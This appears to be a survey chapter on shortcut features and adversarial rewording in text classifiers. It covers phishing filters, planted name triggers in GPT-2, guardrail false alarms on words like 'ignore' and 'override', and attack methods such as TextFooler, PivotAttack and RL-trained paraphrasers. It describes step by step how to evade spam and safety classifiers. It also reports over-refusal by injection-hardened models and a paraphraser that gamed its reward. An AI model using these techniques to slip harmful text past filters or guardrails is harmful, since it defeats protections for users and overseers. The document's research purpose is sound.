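Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, wrote workplace emails for a fictitious company with the help of a language model. Most of the emails come in pairs, so that an honest payroll notice, for example, has a phishing counterpart on the same subject. Urgent language appears in 43 of the 69 phishing emails and 8 of the 77 legitimate ones, so 84% of the emails with urgent language are phishing. That share has a z-score of 4.9 against an even split, and in the rejection model it corresponds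 to a collector who discards about four in five of the honest urgent emails. But the 84% reflects the researchers' choices, since they did not sample the emails from real inboxes. They steered how often each cue appeared, partly to match an earlier set of their own, and deliberately put deadlines into some honest messages so that no single cue would determine the label.

Even if real mail had the same proportions, urgency would be weak evidence at a realistic rate of phishing. If 100 of 10,000 emails were phishing, about 62 phishing emails and 1,030 legitimate ones would contain urgent language, so only about 6% of the urgent emails would be phishing. That is still about six times the starting rate of 1%, so the cue is informative, but a filter that relied on it alone would flag mostly legitimate mail.

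Thirty people sorted the NEST-Phish emails after a short training course that listed urgent or threatening language among nine warning signs. They correctly identified 89% of the legitimate emails and 75% of the phishing emails. Winokur and colleagues counted how many of six cues each email contained: urgency, links, attachments, an impersonal greeting, a sender from outside the company and a request for private details. Each additional cue raised the odds of a correct judgement by nearly half for phishing emails and lowered them by about a third for legitimate ones. People therefore made the same kind of mistake as a classifier that adds up weights. The analysis does not separate the effect of urgency from that of the other five cues, and the course may have taught people to react to all of them.

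Readers without such a course disagree about urgency. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults in the United States simulated phishing emails and asked what made them convincing or unconvincing. Of 82 comments about urgency, 43 described it as making a message more credible and 39 as making it less credible. One participant found a 48-hour deadline realistic, while another became suspicious at any sign of pressure. Offers and rewards were more often persuasive, with 72 of 95 comments favourable, although greed words counted as evidence of malice in Hamid and colleagues' model. Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, so their comments are about credibility, not about telling phishing from honest mail.

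### Words that identify the collection

Phishing researchers often combine several public collections of emails, each with its own vocabulary, period and formatting. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, tested how much a classifier can pick up on these differences. They used six collections, including the Nazario collection, on which Hamid and colleagues' model did so badly. Their two classifiers were linear models that take TF-IDF values as input: a logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier, which finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

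Logistic regression correctly identified which of six collections an email came from 97.2% of the time, and the support vector classifier did so 98.1% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. This matters because some collections contain only one kind of mail. In a pool that includes the Nazario collection, which is all phishing, any word found only in that collection predicts phishing perfectly (r = 1 in the rejection model). A date from the years when the collector was active would count as evidence of fraud and raise the score of an honest email with the same date.

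A collection can be identifiable without a phishing classifier using that information, so Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also inspected the most influential features and masked suspicious ones. They concluded that the classifiers relied partly on collection names, dates, web domains and email headers, as well as on general signs of phishing.

The same models were unstable when trained on one collection and tested on another. Training on five collections and testing on the sixth worked better. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was then 0.82 to 0.90 for logistic regression and 0.76 to 0.89 for the support vector classifier. A plausible reason for the improvement is that markers of one collection are useless in the others, so training on several collections makes the models rely on them less.

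### Planting a shortcut on purpose

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in general. Proving that a classifier uses one is hard with found data, because nobody knows exactly what the data contain. Researchers therefore add shortcuts to the training data deliberately.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, deleted the word "honestly" from a set of short texts labelled with emotions. They then added it to none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. After training on these texts, BERT, a neural language model released in 2018, reached 91.4% accuracy on new texts with the same pattern. When the researchers reversed the pattern, accuracy fell to 20.3%.

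The shortcut could also be a set of phrases or a style of writing. With 15 interchangeable phrases, such as "to be honest" and "frankly speaking", accuracy fell from 91.0% to 50.2%. The network had evidently learned something the phrases had in common, whereas a bag-of-words model needs a separate weight for each word. When formal wording went with one end of the scale and casual wording with the other, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2% when that pairing was reversed. Larger Llama models were not reliably more robust.

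These patterns were extreme because every excited text contained the word. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested how rare a shortcut can be and still work. They cut 24,862 film reviews to two sentences each and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label them positive or negative. They replaced the actor's name with one chosen actor's name in a few positive reviews and with another's in a few negative reviews, matching the actors' gender to keep the sentences coherent. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, using each review with its original name and with each of the two planted names.

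With the planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, roughly 75 of them, the accuracies were:

| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the name suggested the wrong label, accuracy fell by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones, or 33 on average. These figures are means over four training runs with different actors. On negative reviews, the loss was 24 points for one actor and 51 for another.

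When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model relied on them almost completely. It correctly labelled only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that contained the name used in the positive ones. On reviews with their original names, its accuracy was still about 77%, the same as before. An ordinary test on reviews like those in the training set would not have revealed the problem.

Purity is the share of a name's appearances that have the expected label. In the rejection model, a purity of 80% corresponds to r = 0.75. Planting a name with this purity in 0.1% of the training reviews lowered accuracy by 4 points. That frequency amounts to about 25 reviews, which gives a z of 3.0, well below the threshold of about 5 for a large vocabulary. A model can therefore exploit a link that the strict version of the statistical test would miss. The effect at this frequency varied between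 names, however. At 100% purity, two of the four actors' names lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points, while the other two lowered it by less than 1.

### What happens inside the network

Eshuijs and colleagues then traced how the name affects the decision. GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers for each word, which feed-forward blocks and attention heads update layer by layer. A feed-forward block works on one word's list at a time, and earlier research suggests that it retrieves stored facts about that word. An attention head copies information from the lists of earlier words into the list of a later one, so a word's list never depends on the words after it. The label depends on the difference between the logits for "positive" and "negative", which are computed from the list at the end of the input.

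The researchers used a method called path patching, which runs the model three times:

1. They ran a review containing the planted name and recorded the logit difference.
2. They replaced the planted name with a random one of the same length and gender, ran the review again and saved the output of every component.
3. They ran the original review once more, but swapped in the saved output of a single component. If the logit difference changed a lot, that component had been carrying the effect of the name.

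Three attention heads in the last two layers stood out, one much more than the others. No feed-forward block had a significant direct effect. Eshuijs and colleagues call these heads Label Heads because their output directly raises or lowers a label's score. A second round of patching traced the inputs to the Label Heads mainly to the feed-forward block in the first layer. They infer that early blocks attach features to the actor's name, and that the Label Heads give the name extra attention and use those features to shift the final list towards one label.

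When a review names the actor and then adds that the writer dozed off, the push comes from the name's own list, which cannot contain anything about the dozing. In this sense, the model decides before it has processed the whole text. The Label Heads act late, after every word has passed through most of the layers. By then the model has access to the rest of the review, but the push from the name can outweigh it.

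To test how much of the name's effect this circuit explains, the researchers ran reviews containing a random name but replaced the circuit's signals with those from runs using the name planted in negative reviews. On positive reviews, the planted name itself lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%. Replacing only the circuit's signals lowered it to 72.1%, or 57% of the full effect. On negative reviews, where the planted name raises accuracy, the circuit reproduced 69% of the gain.

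The remaining 43% and 31% must come through other paths. The test left out several later feed-forward blocks that behaved somewhat like the first one. The circuit was also less distinct for rarer shortcuts. As the number of planted reviews fell, the effect spread over more components, until the most important head reacted similarly to planted and random names. The experiments covered only one kind of shortcut in one small model. It is unclear whether a phishing classifier handles "urgent" in this way, especially because "urgent", unlike an actor's name, has a meaning relevant to the task.

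The findings gave rise to a way of scoring words, Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads whose output moves the logit difference by more than a set amount, and then calculates for each word

score = the sum, over the selected heads, of (attention to the word) × (label difference in what the head would copy from it)

A word scores highly if a head attends to it and draws evidence for a label from it. In a review that ends with the rating "4/10", the high score goes to "10", because the rating is only clear once both numbers have appeared. The method can mislead when a model uses context, because evidence from a whole sentence may collect in the representation of the closing full stop, which would then look like the most important word.

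Switching off the selected heads to test the diagnosis reduced the average loss caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Nearly all of the remaining loss was on negative reviews, where it was still 11 points. Other ways to reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts involve retraining it.

### Trigger words in harmless requests

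The same question arises for guardrails, which are classifiers that label requests to AI systems safe or unsafe. A student who asks how not to "bomb" a school test, or a programmer who wants to "kill" a computer process, is using a violent word harmlessly. XSTest, a set of prompts built to detect false alarms over such wording, contains 250 safe requests of this type and 200 unsafe requests.

Recent guardrails do well on this test. The guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes out the strongest harmless and harmful readings of a prompt before it decides, and it flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a faster model to do the same comparison without writing it out. That model flagged 4.0%, or 2 fewer prompts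 out of 250.

A model's false-alarm rate on one test set is a poor guide to its rate on another. Islam and colleagues' faster model flagged 40% of the safe prompts in a different collection, AEGIS 2.0. Trigger words may not be the cause, because collections also differ in which prompts are labeled unsafe. An error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guardrail, shows both problems. Some of that guardrail's false alarms came from figurative uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down". In a notable portion of the others, the prompt openly discussed violence, poisoning or theft, and the benchmark's "safe" label was debatable.

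*SelfGuard* (2026) measured false alarms on three sets of 218 harmless inputs, each resembling a different kind of attack. Its detector flagged 6.9% of the role-playing prompts and 18.3% of those with safety-sensitive wording, the highest rate of the three. Vocabulary caused more false alarms than format, even though the detector was trained to use several kinds of evidence.

Some guardrails also raise more false alarms as the number of trigger words increases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack an AI system. Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rate rose from 0 to 3.5%. A classifier that added up a score for each word would show this pattern, because each trigger word would bring the total closer to the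 threshold. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, but a model that never flagged anything would do the same, so this result is informative only alongside the share of real attacks each model catches.

The highest rates come from language models trained to disregard instructions hidden in the documents they read. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with a method called StruQ refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass". One was documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file. A second method, SecAlign, lowered the rate to 3–7% for ordinary texts, but the rate was 45–65% for harmless texts about computer security that contained the same words. The test had only 61 texts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between ordinary and security texts is wide. According to the paper,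 SecAlign's training included harmless security documentation marked as safe, yet the model still learned to react to a trigger word combined with a security topic. Schwartz and Stanovsky expected this kind of failure, because a link to a combination of features can remain after training weakens the link to a single word.

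## How rewording carries a text across the boundary

Rewording can move a harmful text below a classifier's threshold, just as trigger words can push a harmless one above it. The amount of rewording needed depends on how far the text is from the decision boundary.

### The distance to the boundary

As in a neural network's embedding space, the distance is the margin divided by the length of the list of weights:

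distance = (z − z_t) / ‖w‖

Here z_t is the logit at the threshold, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The toy classifier's weights are 1.1 for "urgent", 1.5 for a money amount, 0.9 for "click" and −1.6 for "meeting", so ‖w‖ is √6.83, or about 2.6. The message with the first three cues has a logit of 1.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 it lies 0.57 from the boundary.

The shortest route to the boundary changes all four counts at once, each in proportion to its weight. It ends at a point with 0.76 occurrences of "urgent", 0.67 of a money amount, 0.80 of "click" and 0.35 of "meeting". Nobody can write that message. A writer can change a count only by a whole number, so the smallest possible edit moves the message a distance of 1, nearly twice the length of the shortest route. Even then, some edits cross the boundary and others fall short:

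| Edit to the three-cue message | Logit | Probability | Label at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.82 | Phishing |
| Reword "click" | 0.6 | 0.65 | Phishing |
| Reword "urgent" | 0.4 | 0.60 | Phishing |
| Reword the money amount | 0.0 | 0.50 | Legitimate, by a hair |
| Reword the money amount and "urgent" | −1.1 | 0.25 | Legitimate |
| Keep every cue and add "meeting" | −0.1 | 0.475 | Legitimate |

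Rewording the money amount puts the message exactly on the boundary. The filter flags only messages above the threshold, so it lets this one through, but adding any word with a positive weight would get it flagged again.

The table assumes that the new wording has zero weight. In general, an edit changes the logit by w·Δx, where Δx lists the change in each count. If the substitute for the money amount had a weight of 0.6, the logit would fall by 0.9 instead of 1.5, and the filter would still flag the message.

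In the toy classifier the effects of edits add up, so a writer who knew the weights could find the fewest edits needed to cross the boundary by starting with the largest weight. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the words around it, and an outsider usually doesn't know the weights. Attack methods differ mainly in how they work around these two problems. Some need the weights, some need the classifier's score for each submitted text, and some need only its label. Each text an attacker submits to see the output counts as one query.

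### Adding words from legitimate mail

One of the oldest methods adds words to a message while keeping all its cues, as in the last row of the table. Lowd and Meek tested it in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) on a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the thresholds for a false positive rate of 10%. To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message lay 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose rescaled weights sum to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through.

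An attacker with no access to the filter has to guess which words have negative weights. Random dictionary words backfired because many spammers were padding their messages with them, and the filters had learned to treat them as signs of spam. Common English words worked, but attackers needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked best. With the best such list, attackers needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression.

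An attacker who can submit messages and see the labels does better. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it accepts, and changes one into the other a word at a time until the label changes. In the toy classifier, the messages just before and after the change could be one with a money amount and "click", which has a logit of 0.4, and the same message without "click", at −0.5. The attacker then adds each dictionary word on its own to the flagged one. If the label changes, the word's weight must be −0.4 or lower. "Meeting" passes this test, but a word with a weight of −0.2 fails it, although it too is a sign of legitimate mail.

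A longer version of the search also ranks the useful words by strength, repeating the test with various spam words added to the message. Adding "urgent", for example, raises the message's logit to 1.5, so only a word with a weight of −1.5 or lower can still change the label.

| Filter | Search | Added words that free half the blocked spam | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Any useful words | 59 | 3,083 |
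| Naive Bayes | Strongest words | 29 | 61,982 |
| Logistic regression | Any useful words | 20 | 4,262 |
| Logistic regression | Strongest words | 9 | 68,987 |

The attacker only has to make the queries once, because the same list works for many messages. Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was easier to attack with this search. Its most negative rescaled weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a few words could provide most of the score change an attacker needed. Accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to which filter would better resist the attack.

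The method fails if the two starting messages differ by a word with a very large weight, because few other words can then reverse the label. It also stops working once the filter's owner retrains the filter on messages that contain the added words.

### Replacing the most influential words

Added words leave the suspicious ones in place. TextFooler, a program by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces them with synonyms instead. It needs the classifier's score as well as its label, and works in four steps:

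1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls.
2. It sorts the words by that fall and sets aside function words such as "the".
3. For the most influential word, it collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and that leave the embedding of the whole text close to the original.
4. It tries each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, it uses the one that keeps the text closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

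In the toy message, deleting the money amount lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.50, deleting "urgent" lowers it to 0.60, and deleting "click" lowers it to 0.65. TextFooler would therefore start with the money amount. If the best substitute for the money amount had a weight of 0.6, the logit would fall to 0.6. If the best substitute for "urgent" had a weight of 0.3, the logit would then fall to −0.2, and the search would end after two replacements.

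Ranking words by importance makes the attack much more effective. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

An attack takes roughly two to eight queries per word of text. News articles averaging 885 words took about 4,400 queries each against BERT. Each reworded text is also tailored to one classifier. When Jin and colleagues gave film reviews that had fooled one model to two others, those models still labelled 75% to 90% of them correctly, so an attacker who develops the rewording on a substitute model would lose most of the effect.

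In a collection of real and fake news, it was also easy to make real news look fake to a classifier, but much harder to make fake news look real. A phisher faces the equivalent of the harder task, making a malicious email look legitimate, though results on news articles may not carry over to email.

TextFooler never revises an earlier replacement. A genetic algorithm, which keeps many versions of a text and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones, can undo a bad early choice. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents one that starts from 60 versions of each text and uses only the classifier's scores. In its best case, it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an earlier method lowered it to 27.6%. But it changed nearly twice as many words as the earlier method, and its reworded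 texts were slightly less similar to the originals.

When two attacks differ in both their search method and their rules about which word replacements to allow, it is hard to tell which difference explains a higher success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, separated the two by running TextFooler's search and an older genetic search under identical rules. With loose rules, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. With strict rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search did slightly better both times, using more than 40 times as many queries, but the stricter rules lowered both success rates by about 80 points.

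### Following the boundary inside the network

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can work directly with a text's distance from the decision boundary, as Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) did for neural classifiers in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*.

In each round, the method picks the word whose removal would most lower the probability of the correct label. It then finds the direction from the text's embedding to the nearest point on the boundary, and calculates how far each synonym of the chosen word would move the embedding in that direction. It substitutes the synonym that moves the embedding farthest, or keeps the original word if every synonym would move it backwards.

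In one example, a recurrent neural network at first correctly labelled a review of a dinosaur film as negative. The logits in the table are calculated from the published probabilities.

| Replacement | Distance to the boundary | Probability of "negative" | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 84.2% | 1.67 |
| "boredom" to "ennui" | 0.56 | 76.6% | 1.18 |
| "save" to "preserve" | 0.25 | 62.6% | 0.52 |
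| "unfortunately" to "regrettably" | −0.14 | 42.9% | −0.28 |

In every row, the logit divided by the distance is 2.0 or 2.1, which matches the length of the final layer's weight vector. The toy formula therefore holds in embedding space, as the theory predicts. Rewording moves the review across the classifier's decision boundary while leaving it as negative as it was at the start.

With two labels and a linear final layer, progress along the arrow equals the drop in the logit divided by ‖w‖. The synonym that makes the most progress is therefore the one that lowers the logit most, and an attacker could also find it from the scores. The geometry is more useful when there are several labels, because the arrow then points to the nearest of several boundaries.

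The method fooled a recurrent network on 99% of film reviews by replacing 3% of the words. On news articles with four possible topics, it succeeded on 87% and had to replace 15% of the words. Meng and Wattenhofer suggest that longer texts offer more opportunities, and that a boundary between several classes is harder to cross. The main obstacle is that the method needs the network's weights, which the owner of a mail filter has no reason to publish. It also works only for networks that give each word the same starting embedding in every sentence, which excludes BERT and most later models.

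### Finding anchor words from labels alone

Many services reveal only a decision, such as whether a message arrived. An attacker then learns nothing from deleting a word unless the label changes, and in a text far from the decision boundary, no single deletion changes it. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for anchors. A set of words is a good anchor if the label nearly always stays the same when those words are kept and the others change at random.

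In the toy message, suppose that each unprotected cue disappears with a probability of one half. The filter then flags the following shares of the resulting messages:

| Protected cues | Share of versions flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 3 of 8 |
| "urgent" | 2 of 4 |
| "click" | 2 of 4 |
| Money amount | 3 of 4 |
| Money amount and "urgent" | All |

The money amount is the best single anchor, and adding "urgent" makes the label certain. The attack then replaces the anchor words with near neighbours in embedding space and selects the version closest to the original text.

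Testing each random version takes a query, so the program has to limit how many it tests. It treats the choice between candidate sets of words as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of coins has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate set is a machine, each query is a coin, and the machine pays out when the label stays the same. The program uses its queries where it is least clear which set is better, and builds the anchor by adding one word at a time.

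With a budget of 100 queries per text, PivotAttack changed BERT's label for 47.5% of short film reviews but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews of businesses. TextFooler, which had access to the model's scores and used an average of 827 queries, succeeded on 93% of Yelp reviews. Those reviews average about 150 words in Jin and colleagues' version of the collection, so 100 queries are too few to test each word once.

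Training the classifier for its task also made the attack harder. Under attack, the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 changed its label for 16.1% of Yelp reviews when given only instructions, and for 3.9% after training on such reviews.

The anchors explain only part of the success. When Liang, Xiao and colleagues replaced the anchor with randomly chosen words in a test on a recurrent network, the success rate on Yelp reviews fell only from 16.8% to 13.7%. The program builds its anchor greedily because a broader search would use up the budget.

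### Training a program to paraphrase

Replacing words one by one cannot reorder a sentence or turn a statement into a question. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started from a language model that already paraphrased sentences and trained it further, with the classifier's mistakes as its goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned a high one. The reward for each paraphrase was

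reward = the fall in the classifier's score for the correct label, if the paraphrase passes every check, and 0 otherwise

up to a scaling factor and a cap. The checks cover meaning, grammar and length. A further penalty grows as the model drifts away from the original paraphraser, to keep it from writing nonsense.

After training, the paraphraser writes 48 versions of each new text, and the attack succeeds if at least one passes the checks and changes the label. It succeeded on 85.5% of short film reviews and 88.1% of financial news sentences. With the same search method, the untrained paraphraser succeeded on 14.5% and 11.3%. Only one of the word-by-word attacks that Roth and colleagues ran against the film-review classifier did clearly better, at 93.9%, and it needed 976 queries per text.

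The count of 48 excludes training, when the classifier has to score paraphrases of every training text in every round. Doing this work upfront makes sense only for an attacker with many texts to reword, as with Lowd and Meek's word lists. Results also varied widely between training runs, so the published rates come from the best of three.

During training, the model sometimes learned to exploit the reward by cutting a sentence short, contradicting it, piling up punctuation or appending telephone numbers. Roth and colleagues added two of the checks only because they found such exploits in earlier versions of the reward.

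The methods compare as follows. The success rates come from different classifiers, texts and rules, so they are no basis for ranking the methods.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Queries | Wording changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added words, Lowd and Meek | Nothing, or labels | 0, or 3,000 to 69,000 for a reusable list | 9 to 149 words added | Half of blocked spam |
| TextFooler, Jin and colleagues | Scores | 166 for a 20-word review, 1,134 for a 215-word one | 17% and 6% of words | 87% and 85% |
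| Boundary-following, Meng and Wattenhofer | All weights | None, since the attacker runs a copy | 3% of words in film reviews, 15–16% in news | 96–99% and 86–87% |
| PivotAttack | Labels | At most 100 per text | 6% of words in short film reviews, 1% in Yelp reviews | 47.5% and 9.7% |
| Trained paraphraser, Roth and colleagues | Scores | 48 per text, plus training | Any part of the sentence | 86–88% |

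### Whether the reworded text keeps its label

An attack's success rate counts every changed prediction as a classifier error, which is right only if the text's true label stayed the same. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the true label probably changed too. TextFooler reworded the description of a film from "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a human reader's might well too.

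Attackers use automatic checks to avoid such cases. The most common check is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two words or two whole texts. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare words, most attacks use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites farther apart. Ordinary embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar contexts.

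Comparing the embeddings of whole texts is a weak check on whether a rewording preserves meaning, since one wrong word in a long text barely moves the embedding. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which paid raters saw 100 replacements from each of four attacks in context. They rated the claim that each replacement preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). TextFooler's replacements averaged 3.47. An attack called BAE averaged 1.85, the lowest of the four, although it required the highest text similarity. BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, and a word with the opposite meaning often fits.

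*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that methods using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. It also finds that the usual similarity limits let many invalid replacements through.

Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many complete attacks were valid, meaning that every replacement in the text scored above 5, the level of "somewhat agree". If a share q of single replacements is valid, the chance that all i replacements in a text are valid is about qⁱ. For TextFooler q was 24%, which gives 6% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of words each attack changed, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, and about 1% of BAE's.

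These figures depend on the assumption that replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this assumption overstates the share of valid attacks, partly because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate. But it could also understate the share, because texts probably differ in how well they tolerate replacements, and valid replacements may be concentrated in the same texts. If a quarter of texts tolerated any replacement and the rest tolerated none, a quarter of attacks with three replacements would be valid, while the formula would give 1.6%.

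The test also covers meaning, and a reworded text can keep its label but lose some of its meaning. A review that calls a dull film "wordy" instead of "tedious" is still negative. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and reworded texts, the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. Meng and Wattenhofer's raters labeled 92% of the original film reviews correctly and 90% of the reworded ones. For news topics, the figures were 90% and 81%. Human error accounts for part of each shortfall, so comparing the results for original and reworded texts is more informative than comparing either with 100%.

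Rewordings that change a model's label also seem slightly more likely to change how people read a sentence. *Double Perturbation* (2021) describes a search for sentences in which swapping a synonym changes a model's label. Human raters gave the same sentiment before and after the swap for 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the vulnerable sentences the search built from them. Part of the model's apparent fragility near the boundary may therefore come from sentences whose sentiment is unclear to people too.

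A more direct check uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. Roth and colleagues rejected a paraphrase if the estimated probability of a contradiction was 20% or more. They also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the embeddings of the two texts. Still, when people checked a small sample of the financial news sentences, only 59% of the successful paraphrases had kept their true label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-by-word attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. Multiplying the 88% success rate by 59% suggests a rate nearer 52%. The real rate may be higher, because the trained model found an average of 28 successful paraphrases per sentence and only one has to be valid.

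Human ratings can also mislead. Morris and colleagues point out that raters asked whether two long passages are "similar" tend to say yes if only a few words differ. Raters give much lower scores when they see the exact change and are asked whether it preserves the meaning. This helps to explain why Jin and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues reached such different verdicts on the same program.

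### What happened when the limits were tightened

Morris and colleagues tested how often TextFooler would still succeed if it could use only replacements that people accept. Based on human ratings, they raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and reworded texts. They also added a grammar checker, which had found new errors in half of TextFooler's original output. They did not change the search procedure. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5, where 4 means that people agree the meaning was preserved.

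| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On two collections of sentence pairs, attack success fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%. The similarity limit on single words caused most of the drop. Removing it raised success to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker added no more than about two points. Hauser and colleagues saw the same pattern in other attacks. On news articles, requiring a word similarity of only 0.5 cut the success of an attack that had no such limit from 79% to 21%.

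The strict attack was also harder to notice. People shown a mix of original and altered short film reviews could tell which was which 69% of the time for TextFooler and 59% of the time for the strict version, compared with 50% for guessing. In most of these experiments, an odd-sounding text still counts as a success. An odd-sounding phishing email might fail, though, because it also has to fool its reader.

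Rates of 5% to 15% are a fairer measure of these classifiers' weakness to synonyms than 85% to 95%, but they are probably too low. Hauser and colleagues found that raters accepted some replacements with similarities well below 0.9, which the strict limits exclude. The experiment also covers only word replacement. A person or a good paraphrasing model can restate a sentence without changing its meaning or matching it word for word, and a limit on word similarity can't be applied to that kind of rewording. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would fare against paraphrases that truly preserve meaning.

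### Small edits that should change the label

A classifier can also fail by keeping its label when a small edit has changed the correct one. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a test for this in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert edits a text from the test set slightly so that its true label changes. For example, a review that says a film has plenty of jokes but fails in its effect becomes one that praises both. The original text and its altered neighbours form a contrast set.

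Contrast sets rest on the idea of a local decision boundary, which "Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" defines as all the texts within some small distance of a given text, together with their true labels. Since nobody has a satisfactory measure of distance between sentences, the paper leaves experts to judge what counts as small. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in the set correctly. This standard is demanding, since a model that got each text right 90% of the time, independently, would be consistent on only 66% of sets of four.

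"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" introduced contrast sets for ten existing datasets. Models performed up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests, although the editors had not looked for edits that would fool any particular model. A good score on a contrast set would still not prove that a model's decision boundary is right, because an expert can write only a few of the possible variations on each example.

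Adversarial rewording and contrast sets test opposite errors:

| Edit | True label | Classifier's label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial rewording | Stays the same | Changes | Too sensitive to wording |
| Contrast set | Changes | Stays the same | Not sensitive enough to meaning |

The toy classifier makes both errors. A notice from an IT department that warns staff not to click on an urgent message about a sum of money contains all three cues, so its logit is 1.5 and the filter flags it. Removing the negation turns the warning into the request it warned about, but the logit is still 1.5. Adding "meeting" to the request makes the filter accept it. No threshold can fix this, because the four cues do not distinguish a warning from a request.

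A bad classifier can score well when tested for only one of the errors. For example, if a classifier gave every text the same label, rewording would never change its decision, but it would fail every contrast set.

### When the cue is part of the scam

The two tests depend on knowing whether an edit changes the true label, which is hard to tell for some edits. Suppose a scam email impersonates a bank, asks for a password and sets a deadline, and the scammer deletes the deadline. In the toy message, this removes "urgent" and lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.60, or to 0.25 if the money amount is also removed. The edit removes a cue, but also some of the pressure on the victim.

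Whether this counts as adversarial rewording depends on what makes the message phishing. If the label is based on what the sender is doing, the email is still phishing because it impersonates a bank to steal a password. By the same rule, an identical text from the real bank would be legitimate. If the label is based on how the text reads, a calm request may be closer to the boundary than a threatening one, and raters could reasonably disagree. Measuring harm would require estimating how many people would still comply.

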